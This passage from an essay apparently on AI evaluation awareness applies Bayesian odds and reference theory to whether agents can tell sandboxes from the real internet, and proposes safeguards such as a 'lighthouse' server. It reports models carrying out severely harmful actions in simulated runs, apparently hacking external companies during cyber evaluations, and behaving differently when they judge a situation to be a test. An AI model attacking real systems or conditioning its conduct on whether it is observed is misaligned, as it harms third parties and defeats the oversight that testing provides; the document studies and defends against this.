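$$\frac{P(\text{test} \mid y, a)}{P(\text{real} \mid y, a)} = \frac{P(\text{test})}{P(\text{real})} \times \frac{p_{\text{test}}(y \mid a)}{p_{\text{real}}(y \mid a)}$$

If the interfaces are the same, the last fraction is always 1, so the agent ends with the odds it started with.

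The real internet gave the Claude models results that a test would have been unlikely to produce, so they were not in that position. They may have had good reason to think at first that a test was very likely, given their prompts and the many simulations in their training. But if a model starts with odds of 99 to 1 in favor of a test and then gets three independent results, each ten times as likely on the real internet as in a test, its odds should fall to 99 to 1,000. That is a probability of about 9%, and Mythos 5 had far more than three results.

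Rosas and colleagues focus on building efficient tests and do not discuss reference, but their example bears on it. The robot's state after it sees red could be about a card if the deck is real, but with the program there is no card for it to be about. The interface is the same in both cases, so an externalist will conclude that an interface does not determine what an agent's states are about.

This limits what tests in a sandbox, a sealed environment for trying out agents, can establish. If the sandbox has the same interface as a company's network, a model will behave the same way in both, apart from chance. A test can therefore show how often the model would attack, stop or ask for help, and what inferences it would draw. Any narrow contents it has will also be the same in both. But the test cannot show which machines the model's words would refer to on the company's network, or whether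 its statements about them would be true. For example, a model that calls its surroundings simulated is right in the sandbox but would be wrong on the company's network.

Anthropic faced this problem when it recreated the Mythos 5 incident in simulation. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, and a newer model, Mythos 5.1, did so in 33%. In every harmful run, the model correctly treated at least part of its surroundings as fake. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting such behaviour as important evidence anyway. This is sensible when the model reasons badly, because the same reasoning would be just as bad on a real network, where its conclusion would be false.

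The recommendation is less compelling if the sandbox is easy to recognize, for instance because its messages are obviously machine-written. The model's reasoning may then be sound, and it might behave differently on a real network. This problem may be growing. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for Mythos 5.2. In 43% of audit transcripts, the model's internal states suggested that it was treating the situation as a test and that this had influenced a choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1.

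Developers can also try to make an agent's conduct depend less on whether it knows where it is. Anthropic now advises testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because a misconfiguration can make the statement false, but the instruction still applies. A commenter in *claude also hacked external companies during cyber evals* proposes a "lighthouse", a server on the public internet that always reports that it is on the public internet. Sandboxes would contain an imitation that sometimes gives the same answer and sometimes reports that it is in a sandbox. An agent would check before every attack and go ahead only if it got the sandbox answer, which the real lighthouse never gives. If the agent followed this rule, it would stop on the real internet without having to work out where it was.
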